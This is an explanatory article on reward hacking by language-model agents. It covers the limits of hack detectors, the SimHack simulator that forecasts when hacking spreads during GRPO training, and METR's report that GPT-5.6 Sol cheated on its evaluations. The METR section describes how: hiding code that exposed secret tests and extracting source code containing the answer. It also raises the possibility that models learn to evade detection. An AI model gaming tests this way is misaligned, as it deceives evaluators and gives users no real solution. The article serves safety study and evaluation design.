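Detectors also had more trouble naming the type of hack as hacks made up more of the group. This is a problem for training because a successful hack spreads until most attempts contain it, and few honest attempts remain for comparison. A developer could keep honest examples in each group by adding attempts from the earlier checkpoint, but Deshpande and colleagues didn't test this. Their conversations are also synthetic, so detectors may do better or worse on hacks that agents discover themselves.

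False alarms matter more when hacks are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attempts are hacks, and a detector catches half of them while flagging 3.5% of honest attempts. It would raise 50 correct alarms and about 347 false ones. The detector is still useful for choosing which attempts a person should read, but if the reward penalized every flagged attempt, most of the penalties would fall on honest ones.

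### Forecasting when hacking takes over

A developer who can recognise a hack may be able to predict when it will spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of hacking as the first training step when at least half of attempts are hacks. They trained small Qwen models on programming problems with two known loopholes. One let the model write its own test function, and the other let it pass by memorising the examples in the prompt.

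The SimHack simulator leaves out the model's weights. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws a group of attempts, works out their advantages as GRPO would, and changes the probabilities. With $\Delta_t$ the total change in log-odds since training began, the basic update is

$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta A_t)\odot\Delta_t+\eta b_t$$

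where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry and $\eta$ follows the learning rate. The term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, and a hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others. The simulator learns the strength of these effects from a few real runs.

A simplified case shows why the first hacking rate is a poor guide to when the onset will occur. Suppose an agent hacks in 1% of attempts and each training step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of hacking. The rate is 9% after 23 steps and reaches 50% after 46. Starting from 2% would make the onset about 7 steps earlier, while doubling the increase per step would make it 23 steps earlier. In the real runs, some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the onset.

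Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then predicted the onset for one with 4 billion under eight training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Both methods had zero error on one recipe. This would happen if no run reached the onset, because the researchers recorded the last step as the onset in such runs. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

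They also used the simulator to choose the order of training problems. Four orders chosen this way reached the onset of hacking 96.6% later, on average, than four ordinary ones. The paper describes this as training for 96.6% longer without hacking, but by its own definition up to half of the attempts before the onset may be hacks. Some of the ordinary orders, such as putting easy problems first, brought hacking on early, so the gain over a random order alone may differ. Accuracy before the onset, counting only correct solutions without hacks, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

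Sampling more attempts per problem also made hacking start earlier. If a hack has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, it appears at least once in 15% of groups of 16 attempts and 47% of groups of 64, so larger groups give GRPO an earlier chance to reinforce it.

One advantage of forecasting over penalising detected hacks is that the detector is not part of the reward, so training does not reward the agent for hiding its hacks. But forecasting only covers hacks that a detector already recognises, and a recipe that delays hacking still leads to it if training continues. The evidence comes from two small models and one kind of programming problem. For now, the method suits developers who want to compare training recipes with little compute. The ten runs of the smaller model took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger one took about 49.

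### When the agent games the evaluation

An agent can still cheat on an evaluation that is kept separate from training. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of frontier models, reported in June that it couldn't reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures to estimate its chance of success at each length. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

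| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The estimates differ so much partly because there are few long tasks. The suite had 228 tasks after an expansion that METR (2026) announced in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Suppose an agent attempts eight long tasks, solves two, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves out those four tasks, which leaves only four results. METR said that leaving out the cheating gave it no data on several informative long tasks.

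How to score cheating depends on what the test measures. In a regression test of useful work, cheating should count as failure, because the user doesn't get a solution. In a test of capability, counting it as failure may underestimate the model, since an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it. The developer has to choose a scoring rule in advance and apply it to both versions of the model. Otherwise, the scoring alone could make a new version that cheats more appear to have improved or declined by a factor of more than 20.

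METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The rate of detected cheating is hard to compare between versions, because a lower rate could mean that the model cheats less or that it has learned to avoid detection. A regression test that counts only detected cheating would show an improvement in either case. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it.
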